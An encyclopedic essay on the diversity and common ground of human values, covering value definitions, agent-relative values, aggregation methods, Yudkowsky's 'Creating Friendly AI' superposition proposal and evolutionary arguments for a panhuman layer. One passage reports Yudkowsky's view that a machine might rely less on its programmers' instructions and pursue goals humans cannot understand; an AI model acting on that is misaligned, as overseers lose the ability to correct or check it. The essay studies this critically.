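# Diversity and Common Ground in Human Values, and Whether One Description Can Cover Them

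## What it means to describe the values of humanity

Human values are the things people treat as worth having, doing or protecting for their own sake, such as health, freedom, the safety of their children or the favour of a god. Psychologists measure them with questionnaires, anthropologists compare them across societies, and philosophers ask whether some are better justified than others. People share much of their psychology but still disagree about what matters, so it is an open question whether a single account could describe the values of humanity as a whole. The answer depends partly on facts about how much values vary and whether a "panhuman" layer of psychological adaptations, common to nearly everyone, underlies that variation. It also depends on whether "the values of humanity" means a list, an average or something more elaborate, since these can lead to different conclusions about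 the same people.

### Values, preferences, norms and moral judgements

A value must matter to a person for its own sake and guide that person's choices across many situations. Honesty meets the second condition because it can bear on work, sport, politics and friendship. Psychologists have long insisted on this breadth. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) lists six features of values on which theorists had gradually converged since the 1950s. Values are beliefs tied to feeling, refer to desirable goals, apply beyond any particular action or setting, and serve as standards for judging people, policies and events. They are also ordered by importance, and what a person does depends on the trade-off among several of them.

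Schwartz's definition does not require that people want the goal for its own sake, and his examples include wealth and cleanliness, which many people want mainly for what they bring. The stricter wording, which does require this, helps predict what people will do. If a woman saves money only to pay for her mother's care, she values her mother's welfare, and anyone who lists "wealth" among her values will wrongly expect her to keep saving once the care is free.

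A value priority is the weight a person gives one value relative to others. Behaviour is a poor guide to priorities because most acts involve several values at once, so two people who do the same thing may have quite different priorities. In Schwartz's example, going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence (concern for the people one deals with often) but mean giving up some pleasure, independence and excitement.

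A momentary preference is narrower than a value. It ranks the options someone faces now, and it can change with circumstances while the person's values stay the same. Schwartz uses survey questions by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart to illustrate the danger of confusing the two. Respondents choose among goals for their country, and the researcher then classes them as "materialist" (concerned with economic and physical security) or "post-materialist" (concerned with freedom, self-expression and the quality of life). When Clarke and colleagues replaced the goal of fighting rising prices with creating more jobs, the number of people in each class changed substantially. The jobs wording produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices wording produced more when inflation was high, so the answers depended partly on the state of the economy. Even a stable answer can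 mislead, because someone who puts free speech first may be tolerant or may belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government.

Values and preferences also run together in research on AI value alignment, the attempt to make artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with human values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers from that field. In 79% of them the researchers neither defined nor described values, in 82% they let preferences stand in for values, and in 91% they named no particular group of people whose values they had in mind. These figures need some caution. Pairs of readers agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values. The sample also grew out of four well-known works, most of them on training models with human feedback, where preference data is the raw material, so preferences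 were likely to dominate. Smart and colleagues borrow from the anthropologist David Graeber a distinction that helps to explain the slippage. In sociology "values" are conceptions of what is good or proper in life, whereas in economics "value" is the degree to which people desire a thing, as measured by what they would give up for it. (Graeber also lists a linguistic sense, which has to do with the meaning of words.)

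The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for its members in different situations. According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, whose account appears in the encyclopedia's *Social Norms* (2011), people want to follow a social norm only if they expect others to follow it and believe that others think everyone should. A value need not depend on these expectations about other people.

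Norms can therefore be a bad guide to what people care about. In one study, all the landlords interviewed would have let a flat to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. If an observer had asked them about the prevailing norm, they would have described a disapproval that none of them felt. Norms can also exist where nobody is seen following them. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull described starving Ik hunters who went out alone to avoid sharing their catch. They took this trouble because they still recognised an obligation to share.

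A moral judgement is a verdict on a case, for instance that this act was wrong or that this official deserves blame. Such verdicts depend on beliefs about the facts as well as on values, so two people with the same values can reach opposite verdicts because they disagree about what happened. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Normativity* describes a family of views which hold that people often judge from gut feeling, and that the strength of the feeling may explain why they treat some breaches as serious moral matters and others as breaches of convention. Many values never lead to moral judgements. Someone may value excitement and novelty, for example, without thinking that people who stay at home do wrong.

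### Three senses in which people share a value

Suppose a tannery pollutes the river running through a village. Two villagers, Anna and Karim, both feel sympathy easily. Anna sympathizes with the fishing families downstream, and Karim with the tannery workers, who would lose their wages if the place closed. Their shared capacity for sympathy leads them to opposite sides of the dispute.

Now suppose that Anna and Karim both want this river clean for its own sake. They value the same state of the world, so whatever satisfies Anna on that point also satisfies Karim. They may still disagree about what to do, because Anna would close the tannery to clean the river and Karim would support no more than a small tax. They would give the river the same priority only if they also ranked it the same way against wages and everything else at stake.

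Evidence that people share a capacity, an object of value or a set of priorities is weak evidence that they share the others. Nearly everyone may have the capacity to feel sympathy, but people can still differ in whom they feel it for and what they will give up because of it. If a survey finds that nine in ten people favour clean rivers, it identifies an object they value, but researchers would have to ask about trade-offs to learn anything about their priorities.

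### Agent-relative value

Two people can describe what they value in the same words and still care about different things, because "my" and "our" refer to different things for different speakers. Suppose two mothers each want "my child" to win the same prize. The same description fits both mothers, but they cannot both get what they want. Such values are agent-relative, meaning that their content refers to the person who holds them.

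Thomas Nagel gave the idea an exact form, for reasons rather than values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains it with the example of telephoning a friend. Let *p* stand for any person and *A* for any event, and compare two principles:

- If *A* will make someone happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.
- If *A* will make *p*'s friend happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.

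In the principle about "someone", the condition does not contain the letter *p*, so the same event gives everyone who can promote it the same reason. Philosophers call such a reason agent-neutral. In the principle about friends, the condition does contain *p*, so which events satisfy it depends on the person. The same is true of "*p* wants *p*'s child to win". Substituting each mother for *p* gives conflicting goals, because a win for one mother's child is a defeat for the other's. If both mothers had wanted the prize to go to the child who had worked hardest, they would have shared a goal and could have disagreed only about which child that was.

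Derek Parfit, who introduced the terms, called a moral theory agent-relative when it gives different agents different aims. *Normative Reasons and the Agent-neutral/Relative Dichotomy* notes that there is no consensus on what the distinction applies to: Nagel draws it among values, reasons and principles, Parfit among theories, and others among rules or predicates. PhilPapers' *Agent relative value* includes values among the things that can be agent-relative. In its example, which is close to the case of the two mothers, a person has a reason to act because the act will make his or her own daughter happy.

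Agent-relative aims can also be self-defeating. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, discusses Parfit's idea of a directly collectively self-defeating theory. If everyone successfully follows such a theory, each person's aims under it are achieved less well than if no one had followed it. This could happen to the two mothers. If each spends the family savings on coaching, their children's chances may stay the same, and both families will have lost the money.

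One description of human values can fit nearly everyone even when their goals differ. For example, nearly every parent may want their own children to thrive, but each family wants this for different children, so the description covers about as many separate goals as there are families.

### Four kinds of common description

A common description is one account meant to hold of humanity's values as a whole. It could be any of the following:

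- a list of what everyone values;
- an average of how much people value each thing;
- a distribution, which records how people's valuations spread out as well as where they centre;
- a model with shared components and individual weights, in which the same few concerns are present in everyone and each person gives them a different importance.

In an invented example, a village has a fund that will pay for one project, and three villagers, Marta, Piet and Yusuf, score the candidates from 0 to 10. All three care about health and company, but they weight them differently. Marta gives health a weight of 0.9 and company 0.1, Piet gives them 0.8 and 0.2, and Yusuf gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Each villager scores a project by multiplying its health and company benefits by their own weights and adding the results. The clinic has a health benefit of 10 and a company benefit of 0, so Marta scores it 0.9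 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

| Project | Health benefit | Company benefit | Marta | Piet | Yusuf | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 10 | 0 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| Dance ground | 0 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| Footbridge | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Whoever draws up the list has to decide the minimum score that counts as valuing a project. If the minimum is 3, the footbridge is the only project everyone values, so it gets the fund even though it is nobody's first choice. If the minimum is 1, all three projects qualify and the village can no longer use the list to choose between them.

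The clinic has the highest average, 6, but none of the three villagers gave it a 6. The average would be the same if all three had.

A distribution distinguishes those two villages. It records the clinic's scores as 9, 8 and 1, which shows a village divided two to one. If it covers the projects jointly, it also records that the people who want the clinic are the ones who care least for the dance ground. To reach a decision, the villagers also need one of the many formal rules for combining valuations. A majority vote would choose the clinic. A rule that maximized the least satisfied villager's score would choose the footbridge, where the lowest score is 4 instead of 1.

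The model can also score a project that nobody has voted on. Suppose a bathhouse would bring a benefit of 7 for health and 7 for company. Each villager's weights add up to 1, so each of them should score it 7. Its average would then beat the clinic's, making the bathhouse the new answer. This answer rests on more assumptions than the other three: that health and company are the only concerns, that the villagers mean the same thing by them, and that the estimates of benefit are right. If Yusuf hates undressing in front of his neighbours, for example, the predicted score of 7 would be wrong for him.

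Agent-relative values would complicate this. If each of the three villagers had wanted the road mended outside their own door, the list could have had a single entry that they all shared, "the road outside my door", but they would still have wanted the fund spent in three different places.

Schwartz's theory of values is a model with shared components. Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, distinguish the theory's value structure from its value hierarchy. The structure is a circle on which neighbouring values express similar motives and opposite values conflict, so that acting on one tends to block the other. The hierarchy is the order of importance that a particular person gives to the values. On this account, people face much the same conflicts but resolve them differently. Because the circle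 is continuous, researchers have some choice in how many values to divide it into. The classic version of the theory has 10 and a later one has 19.

Critics doubt that the components are the same for everyone. Smart and colleagues object that Schwartz's scheme is individualistic, and argue that values take their meaning from particular cultural circumstances, so one word may mean very different things in different places. Part of this dispute can be tested. Before researchers can compare the average priorities of two countries, they have to show that the questionnaire works the same way in both. The same questions must group under the same value, each answer must respond equally strongly to that value, and people who give the value equal importance must, on average, give equal answers. Cieciuch and colleagues examined answers from about 3,000 volunteers in six European countries, Israel and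 New Zealand. Women were a majority in every sample. Ten of the 19 values met all these conditions under an exact test, and all 19 did under a looser test that tolerates small differences between countries.

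## The panhuman layer and the superposed description of humanity

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) is a near-book-length plan for building AI systems that would treat people well. It was published by the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Such a plan needs an account of good treatment that holds for humanity as a whole. Yudkowsky proposed to look beneath people's opinions to the psychology they share, and to superpose everyone's preferences at that level to form "one description of humanity". The result would be a distribution of preferences, and the AI would aim for the region where they are most concentrated.

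### A morality that does not depend on the programmer

Suppose two teams are each building an AI system that can improve its own design. One team is devoutly religious, the other wants as little government as possible, and each teaches its system right and wrong. If the systems just adopt their builders' opinions, everyone else's future depends on which team finishes first. In the email *Re: QUES: CFAI*, Yudkowsky (2002) wrote that he had designed his system to answer one question: "How can you make sure that it doesn't matter who the programmers are?"

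He gave two reasons for caring about this. A self-improving system's effects might never end, so a small flaw in its builders could do permanent damage. The programmers also stand in for everyone else, and in his view they would be stealing from humanity if they privileged their own moral views. He therefore thought they should follow only a strategy they would be comfortable seeing another team follow.

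Yudkowsky's strategy was to teach the system the causes of people's moral opinions, which he calls "shapers", as well as the opinions themselves. In his example, someone proposes that requests from people whose surnames end in "p" should count half as much as anyone else's. Most listeners would refuse at once because they see no reason for the exception, and if pressed they would say that all people are morally equal. He attributes that principle to a panhuman pressure towards "moral symmetry", which leads people to justify special treatment by pointing to something special about whoever receives it. If someone then proposed to discriminate by shoe size, a system that had learned only the verdict on surnames would have no guidance, whereas knowing about moral symmetry would let it work out the answer.

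He also expected systems taught by different people to reach similar moral views, because moral arguments have to persuade others. "Look out for John Doe" persuades nobody but John Doe, so speakers learn to give reasons that a mixed audience could accept, and their reasons tend to become more general the more often someone asks them "why?" Many of these reasons are rationalizations, which people invent after reaching a conclusion that suits them. Yudkowsky thought this did little harm to his plan, because a machine that learned the public-spirited reasons without the habit of rationalizing would act on them more consistently than its teachers do. Nobody had built such a machine, but he predicted that two of them, taught by different people, would have moral philosophies much closer together than those of their teachers.

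### Three layers of a person

Yudkowsky divides a person into three layers. The panhuman layer consists of complex functional adaptations, which are evolved traits with several parts that work together. He counts such an adaptation as panhuman if at least about 99% of people without neurological disorders have it. He expects nearly all of them to meet that threshold, because each part could spread only where the other parts were already common. The Gaussian layer consists of differences of degree, such as the strength of an emotion, which usually follow a bell curve. The personal layer consists of an individual's beliefs, memories and acquired ideas.

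Anger can illustrate the division. Suppose nearly everyone can become angry when cheated. That capacity would belong to the panhuman layer, and differences in how quickly people get angry would belong to the Gaussian layer. Whether a person considers charging interest to be cheating would depend on what they had learned, so it would belong to the personal layer.

Yudkowsky used these layers to define independence from the programmer. The system's morality had to rest on the panhuman and Gaussian layers and use nothing from the programmer's personal layer. He doubted that anything in the personal layer would matter to the final outcome. If something did, he would settle it by a majority vote of humanity, preferably of humanity in a "normative" form, his term for an idealized version of how people think.

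### Clouds and their superposition

To combine people's preferences, Yudkowsky pictures them in a configuration space, an imaginary space in which every point is one complete way things could be. His glossary gives an example with three numbers, each between 0 and 5. Their combinations fill a cube, and those that add up to less than 5 occupy one region of it. A preference also marks off a region, which he calls a cloud. Its edges are soft because events can satisfy the preference strongly, weakly or not at all.

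He then lays the clouds of all humans over one another. He gives no formula, but the natural reading is addition. If *s*ᵢ(*x*) is how well outcome *x* satisfies person *i*, the superposition at *x* is

*S*(*x*) = *s*₁(*x*) + *s*₂(*x*) + … + *s*ₙ(*x*),

and its peak is the outcome with the highest total. Yudkowsky expected that for anything in the panhuman layer the combined cloud would be only slightly larger than one person's and would still have "a clearly defined center". An outcome squarely in that centre counts as grounded in humanity.

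Selfish preferences add up differently because they are agent-relative. Everyone may want to come out ahead, but each person's cloud surrounds a different outcome, so the combined cloud is very thin. He claims that altruism "builds up very strongly", especially when people express it without referring to themselves. He compares the difference to that between ordinary light and a laser, whose waves are in step and reinforce one another. The comparison is slightly misleading because light waves can cancel one another, whereas nothing in the sum above is negative. Selfish preferences remain in the total, spread over so many outcomes that none stands out.

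### The candy bar and "sufficient" convergence

One objection is that this procedure gives selfish people almost no influence, even though they have preferences too. Yudkowsky replies with an example of two children arguing over a candy bar. The boy says he should get all of it, and the girl says they should each get half. A mediator who split the difference would give him three-quarters and her one-quarter, which is unfair. Yudkowsky argues that if 95% of humanity agrees that half and half is fair, the result should not shift even if each of the remaining 5% thinks it fairer to own the whole solar system. People may settle other matters by compromise, but the majority decides what counts as fair at this most basic level.

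The example shows that splitting the difference is not neutral. If the girl had also demanded the whole bar, the midpoint would have been half each, so she loses a quarter of the bar by asking only for her fair share. But the example is unusually simple. If the boy had bought the bar, or the girl had just eaten one, many people would no longer be sure that equal shares were fair, and they would disagree about how much these facts matter. The 95% figure is also a supposition, since Yudkowsky cites no survey of what people think is fair.

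He did not insist that everyone's preferences lead to a single answer. An answer would be "sufficiently" convergent if it met three requirements:

- *Definitional feasibility.* The answer must be at least as definite as people's existing intuitions. Probably 95% of people, he says, would agree that a machine should not exterminate humanity in order to solve a famous mathematical problem.
- *Navigational feasibility.* The answer must be at least as good as one that any living human would develop, or any human mind that had moved onto a computer and made itself superintelligent. Any extra risk must be small compared with the risk of catastrophe from other causes, such as biological warfare.
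- *Normative political feasibility.* Whatever remains undecided must matter far less to each individual than the benefits that everyone receives, or else nobody must be able to predict who will gain from it.

Definitional feasibility is easy to meet, because people who agree that extermination is bad can disagree about almost everything else. Normative political feasibility requires less agreement than one might expect. If a machine could cure every disease, two neighbours might each accept its help without caring much which of them got their way about the local park. This reasoning holds when people are willing to give way on their remaining disagreements in exchange for health or wealth. But someone who considers a disputed practice sacrilege may refuse any amount of health as compensation.

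### Shared atoms and individual molecules

In June 2002, a member of the SL4 mailing list signing as Anand asked which panhuman characteristics make up human moral thinking. Yudkowsky said his book argued that such a set exists but did not specify it. The machine would have to find it by reasoning backwards from the particular people it observed.

Yudkowsky described how this might work for altruism. The machine starts with the programmers' moral statements and models the thoughts that produced them. Most of what it finds will be peculiar to those programmers, but some elements may be emotions that nearly everyone has, such as one that makes the thought of helping somebody feel joyful in certain circumstances. He calls these shared elements "atoms" and a person's actual moral judgements "molecules", which are complex structures distinctive to that person. Empathy, the act of taking another's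 viewpoint, is also an atom.

The distinction makes the claim about a panhuman layer more plausible, because the claim no longer implies that people agree on moral questions. It also makes the superposition harder to carry out. He says an atom is not itself a moral judgement. Sympathy favours no outcome until it combines with beliefs from the personal layer about who is suffering and why, which is how Anna and Karim came to disagree about the polluted river. A machine that superposed only their atoms would have no clouds of outcomes to add up. Superposing their molecules would provide the clouds, but would also bring back the personal material that Yudkowsky wanted to keep out of the foundations.

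### Private selfishness and group partiality

Even if the machine could obtain everyone's clouds, altruism might not win. In an invented example, 1,000 people must decide how to divide some goods, and each has 10 points to spread over the possible outcomes. Each puts 9 points on "everything to me" and 1 point on "equal shares". Equal shares scores 1,000, while each selfish outcome scores 9 because only one person supports it. Yudkowsky's prediction holds comfortably here, even though 90% of the weight is on selfish outcomes.

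This version treats each outcome as all or nothing, whereas his clouds have soft edges. Suppose instead that a person's selfish satisfaction is 9 times the share of the goods they receive. Selfish satisfaction then totals 9 whether one person takes everything or all 1,000 people receive a thousandth each. Selfish desires add the same amount to every possible division, so they do cancel, in the sense that they don't affect which division wins. If people care less about extra goods the more they already have, selfish desires even favour equality. With satisfaction equal to 9 times the square root of the share, equal division yields a total of about 285, while sole ownership still yields 9.

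Now suppose that 300 of the 1,000 people belong to one group and put their 9 points on "everything to our group".

| Outcome | Score if all 1,000 are privately selfish | Score if 300 favour their group |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Everything to one particular selfish person | 9 | 9 |
| Everything to the group | 0 | 2,700 |

The group takes everything, and 700 people receive nothing. The equal-shares option still loses if the members' satisfaction rises in proportion to their group's share. It gains some support from them, because their group would get 30% of the goods, but its score reaches only about 1,816.

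In the all-or-nothing version, 112 people are enough, since 112 × 9 = 1,008. If each person puts weight *e* on equal shares and each member of a group puts weight *g* on the group, the group wins once its fraction of the population exceeds *e*/*g*. Here that threshold is one-ninth, or about 11%, and it would be the same in a population of eight billion. Adding people spreads private selfishness across more individuals but doesn't weaken group partiality. Equal shares is safe from every group smaller than half the population only if people give it at least a third of their weight. With the weights used here, it would also survive if the population split into ten groups of 100, since each group would score 900 against 1,000 for equal shares.

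Yudkowsky could object that group membership belongs to the personal layer, so the superposition would exclude "everything to our group". Only a general capacity for loyalty would be panhuman. But a commitment to equal shares may also be partly learned, so a strict rule against learned content could exclude it too.

He could also appeal to moral symmetry, since the group wants special treatment and must give a reason for it. In his surname example, the person proposing discrimination argues that people whose names end in "p" are responsible for 90% of all mime performances. The machine can check that claim and reject it if it is false. It cannot as easily reject the argument of a group that says, truthfully, that its ancestors cleared the land. That reason is general in form, because anyone whose ancestors had cleared land could use it, and whether it justifies a larger share is a moral question.

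### When there is no clearly defined centre

Suppose half the people in a town want the church bell to ring ten times a day and half want it never to ring. The average is five times a day, which nobody wants. If people will accept only small departures from their ideal, the superposition of their preferences has one peak at 0, another at 10 and almost nothing at 5.

With broader clouds the result can change. If each person's satisfaction follows a bell curve, and all the curves have the same height and width, the two camps merge into a single peak only when their ideals are no more than two standard deviations apart. For the church bell, the standard deviation would have to be at least 5, so someone who wanted silence would still be about 60% satisfied with five rings a day. Preferences about room temperature may well merge, since most people are comfortable over overlapping ranges of several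 degrees. It would take evidence to tell whether preferences about punishment, sex or religion also merge, because the definition of the panhuman layer doesn't settle this.

Yudkowsky considered this possibility in his 2002 reply, after another member of the list had raised it. He wrote that if there is a space of equally good answers with no central point, the best option is probably to pick a "typical" point without regard to one's own position. For the church bell, this would mean choosing 0 or 10 instead of 5, so that at least half the town would be content. The choice would also be independent of the programmers, but so would a coin toss, and a coin toss would not reveal what the town as a whole valued.

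### Peaks, votes and total weight

Judged by total weight, the 1,000 people in the example are mostly selfish, which predicts their behaviour fairly well, but judged by the highest peak, they value equal shares. The main reason to prefer the peak is that nobody can give all the goods to each person, so their 9,000 selfish points do not add up to support for any possible outcome. This is a good reason to use peaks when choosing an outcome, but a weaker reason to treat the peak as a description of the people, because the peak leaves out most of what motivates them. It also gives no special standing to altruism, since "everything to our group" is a possible outcome too, and would have the highest peak if 112 people supported it.

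Yudkowsky uses peaks and majority votes interchangeably, but they can give different results. If 300 of 1,000 people favour their group and the other 700 are selfish, the group has the highest peak. It would also win an election in which people voted only for their favourite outcome, with 300 votes against one for each selfish person. But in a direct vote between the group and equal shares, the 700 outsiders would choose equal shares and win. Majority voting therefore protects people from a determined minority, though a group of 501 could still take everything.

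He might answer that the children in his example are arguing about what is fair, and that people should vote on fairness instead of on what they want. Members of the group might then vote against their own interest. But he also says that people bend some beliefs in their own favour, including the belief that their political views are correct, so many members may sincerely think their group deserves more. In his 2002 email, Yudkowsky doubted whether a machine that based its morality on a majority vote would have a morality of its own. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which replaced the proposal, allows a strong preference held by 10% of humanity to counter a weak one held by 60%.

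### Who decides which traits are good

Yudkowsky intended to set a human ability at the high end of the bell curve or beyond if it is good according to the network of shapers. If the level of an ability matters but is neither good nor bad in itself, he would take the level from the superposition.

His 2002 email applies this to altruism. The machine could give the emotion its average human strength, or conclude that more is better and choose the maximum. To test the maximum, it would model a programmer's moral thinking with altruism at that level. If that programmer or the others recognized the outcome as a stronger and more altruistic philosophy, the machine might begin to rely on altruism itself and rely less on what the programmers had told it.

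An average setting would describe people as they are, at least roughly. A maximum setting would describe an ideal that few or no people meet, and somebody has to judge that it is better, which in this test is up to the programmers. A team that admired loyalty could run the same test with loyalty turned up, approve of the result and build a different machine. Yudkowsky set out to avoid this dependence on programmers.

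His safeguard is "renormalization", in which the system uses the whole of its morality to judge each part. An arbitrary rule about surnames would fail because nothing else in that morality supports it. He called this conclusion "still very tentative" in April 2001. The safeguard seems well suited to removing isolated errors, but loyalty is connected to promises, gratitude, family and much else that people care about. A morality built around loyalty and one built around impartial altruism might therefore each survive being judged by its own standards.

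Yudkowsky expected the programmers to have less say later in the process, once they accepted that the machine's moral judgement had become better than theirs. Rafal Smigrodzki, another member of the mailing list, asked whether the machine might then develop goals that followed from the panhuman layer but that unenhanced humans could not understand. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: Understanding CFAI*, saw nothing wrong with this and suggested that people might raise their own intelligence. Until they did, they could not tell a correct but incomprehensible account of human values from a mistaken one.

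### The evidence offered for the proposal

Members of the list also asked Yudkowsky for evidence. In a follow-up message, again headed *Re: QUES: CFAI*, one of them quoted the claim that altruism builds up when all humans are superposed and asked what supported it. Anand (2002) returned to the subject in September in *QUES: CFAI*, quoting an earlier exchange in which he had asked what evidence cognitive science has for panhuman characteristics in moral thinking. Yudkowsky had referred him to "The Psychological Foundations of Culture", by John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, for an explanation of why complex adaptations are almost always common to a whole species.

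If that reasoning is right, it supports a panhuman layer, which probably includes some of the machinery behind moral judgement. It does not show that altruism builds up across people, because that depends on whom they want to help. Suppose that 1,000 parents each put 9 points on "everything to my child" and 1 point on "equal shares". They are altruists in the ordinary sense, but if no two of them share a child, each child's outcome scores only 9, as the selfish outcomes did.

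## Why evolution might produce a shared layer

Yudkowsky's panhuman layer depends on the claim that members of a sexually reproducing species will nearly all have the same complex adaptations. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) defended this claim in detail in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*. They wanted to explain how people could share one human nature when each person has a unique set of genes. They argued that sexual reproduction breaks up any complex adaptation whose genes vary much from person to person, so natural selection can build complex adaptations only from genes that almost everyone has.

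### The argument from recombination

The argument starts from the claim that a complex adaptation needs many genes. No single gene could specify the uterus, milk glands and hormone receptors that a woman needs to bear and feed a child, and Tooby and Cosmides put the number in the thousands. They expected complex mental mechanisms to need many genes too. Researchers in artificial intelligence had found that even moving half a dozen blocks takes very complex procedures, and finding a mate or cooperating with others is presumably harder. Their claim about the mind is an inference from bodies and machines, since Tooby and Cosmides did not identify the genes behind any particular mental mechanism.

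Recombination shuffles genes when two parents have a child, and each parent passes on a random half of their genes. Suppose a woman has one copy of each of six rare gene variants that together produce a new mental ability, and her partner has none of them. If the variants are unlinked, meaning that she passes on each one independently of the others, each child has a (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64, chance of receiving all six. The chance for each grandchild is 1 in 4,096. The ability could therefore disappear with her even if it were extremely useful.

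Recombination does not damage a complex adaptation when both parents have the same genes for it, just as swapping identical parts leaves a product unchanged. Tooby and Cosmides therefore concluded that these genes must be nearly universal.

The blog post *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (Yudkowsky, 2008) restates the argument with a calculation. If an adaptation needs six genes, and each is independently at a frequency of 10%, the chance of having all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. This treats 10% as the share of people who have each gene. But people carry two copies of most genes. If 10% of copies are the right version and one copy is enough, 19% of people have each gene and about one in 21,000 has all six, which is still far too few for selection to favour the combination.

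The same arithmetic shows how common the genes must be before most people have a working whole, if the loss of any one gene ruins it:

| Share of people with each gene | Share with all 6 genes | Share with all 50 genes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | one in a million | effectively none |
| 90% | 53% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 94% | 61% |
| 99.98% | 99.9% | 99% |

An adaptation with 50 indispensable genes would meet Yudkowsky's 99% threshold only if each gene were very nearly universal. Real adaptations tolerate more genetic variation, because many genetic changes make a part work only slightly better or worse.

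Yudkowsky adds that if gene B works only in the presence of gene A, it brings little advantage until A is common. Once B, C and D all depend on A, a change that would improve A by itself may break the others, so A tends to stay as it is. He infers that Einstein had very nearly the same brain design as anyone else. Einstein may have had a lucky collection of small improvements, but each of his children would have inherited only about half of them.

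### Genetic variety within one design

If selection favours a uniform design, the large genetic variation among people needs explaining. Tooby and Cosmides attribute much of it to disease. Germs can go through nearly a million generations during one host's life, which gives them time to adapt to that host's proteins. If parents produced genetically identical children, germs adapted to the parent could infect the children just as easily. Sexual reproduction instead gives each child a new combination of proteins. Tooby and Cosmides compare people to three houses with the same floor plan, built of wood, brick and stone. The layout is the same for the residents of each house, but termites from the wooden house cannot eat the other two.

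This is why a trait can be inherited without being heritable. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. Children inherit the genetic instructions for growing two legs, but leg number has a heritability of zero because it hardly varies at birth. Similarly, everyone might inherit a mechanism for aggression, while small genetic differences made some people quicker to anger. How quickly people anger would then be heritable, even though the mechanism they share would not be.

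### A gene whose partner is still rare

Yudkowsky overstated how common gene A must be before selection can favour B. One reader of *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* objected that B can spread when only 20% of the population has A, provided B does no harm to the other 80%. For example, if B gives people with A 5% more surviving children, its average advantage across the population is 1%. In a simple model, B then rises from 1% of the population to 99% in about 900 generations, compared with about 180 if everyone had A. B can spread even if it harms people without A, as long as it reduces their number of surviving children by less than 1.25%.

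Evolution can assemble an adaptation gradually, as in the objection, but that gives little reason to expect large groups of people with different complex machinery. As B spreads, A becomes more useful, so both will usually become common. B's average advantage also shrinks with each additional partner it needs. If it needed five, each at 20%, it would help only one person in 3,125, and its average advantage would fall to about 0.0016%, which chance could easily outweigh.

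The one important exception is if some other pressure holds A at 20% indefinitely. B could then still become universal, but A would act as a switch, because B would work only in the people who also had A.

### Stable minorities and switches

Selection can hold a gene at an intermediate frequency if the gene is more useful when it is rare. Tooby and Cosmides give the example of moths that are either brown or green. Birds learn to look for the more common colour, so moths of the rarer colour survive better until they become common. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and it can also apply to behaviour.

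Suppose animals compete in pairs for food worth 2 points, and losing a fight subtracts 10. "Hawks" always fight. "Doves" retreat from hawks and share with other doves. When two hawks meet, one gains 2 and the other loses 10, so they average −4. If 20% of the population are hawks, a hawk's average result is 0.2 × (−4) + 0.8 × 2 = 0.8. A dove gets nothing from a hawk and 1 from another dove, so its average is also 0.8. If either type becomes more common, it does worse than the other, and the population returns to 20% hawks.

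Tooby and Cosmides accept that such mixtures exist, but they deny that hawks and doves could depend on two different sets of many genes, because their offspring would inherit a scrambled selection from both. Every individual must instead have the genes for both designs, with a switch that determines which set becomes active. For sex, the switch is a gene on the Y chromosome in humans and the temperature of the eggs in alligators. The same 80–20 mixture could arise without any permanent types if every animal fought one time in five.

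Yudkowsky allowed only one exception to psychological unity, the difference between the sexes. He argued that in other cases the better of two adaptations would drive out the worse. This is too strict, because in the example of hawks and doves neither strategy is better at all frequencies. Tooby and Cosmides were more cautious and set three tests for a human personality type that selection maintains in this way. Several traits must vary together, the combination must make sense as a strategy, and the strategy must become less successful as it becomes more common. They knew of no personality trait that had passed all three.

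Genes can also escape shuffling if they lie so close together on a chromosome that parents nearly always pass them on as a block. The woman with six rare variants would then give the full set to about half her children. Tooby and Cosmides replied that this may happen with very few interacting genes, but that nobody had observed it in humans for a set of 20 or more genes.

People with the same genes can develop different priorities if cues from the environment switch their development onto different paths. Tooby and Cosmides expected such cues to be more common than genetic switches in personality, because a genetic switch commits a person at conception to a strategy that may not suit their circumstances. They suggest, for example, that children treat their family's behaviour as a sample of the society they will live in, so that violent treatment prepares them for a violent world. This would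 explain why abused children are more often aggressive as adults. But violent parents also pass on their genes, and many of them may live in dangerous places, so this pattern does not prove that the mechanism exists.

### Differences of degree

Tooby and Cosmides thought that most heritable differences in personality were noise or by-products of the genetic variety that protects people from disease. Later work has undermined this part of their account. *The evolution of personality disorders* reports that personality affects survival, mating and reproduction in many species, so natural selection should act on it. Penke, Denissen and Miller (2007), in *The evolutionary genetics of personality*, also rejected the idea that these differences do not affect reproduction.

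Mutation might maintain the differences. Each person has around 70 new mutations, and so many genes affect the brain that selection cannot remove harmful variants as fast as new ones appear. Penke and colleagues thought this best explained differences in intelligence. For personality, they proposed that the same trait helps people in some environments and harms them in others, so no single level of a trait such as boldness is best everywhere.

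Mutation may matter for personality too. *Heritability and Fitness Correlates of Personality in the Ache*, a study of a population in Paraguay, cites evidence that rare gene variants account for most of the genetic effects on personality, as expected if mutation keeps supplying them. However, *Strong amplification of quantitative genetic variation* (2026) points out that in the usual models, a trait can be both under strong selection and highly heritable only if a huge part of the genome affects it.

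Neither explanation weakens the case for shared machinery. A thousand gene variants that each make someone slightly more anxious don't have to work together, so recombination can shuffle them freely. But if these differences affect how people live and reproduce, dismissing the Gaussian layer as noise is misleading.

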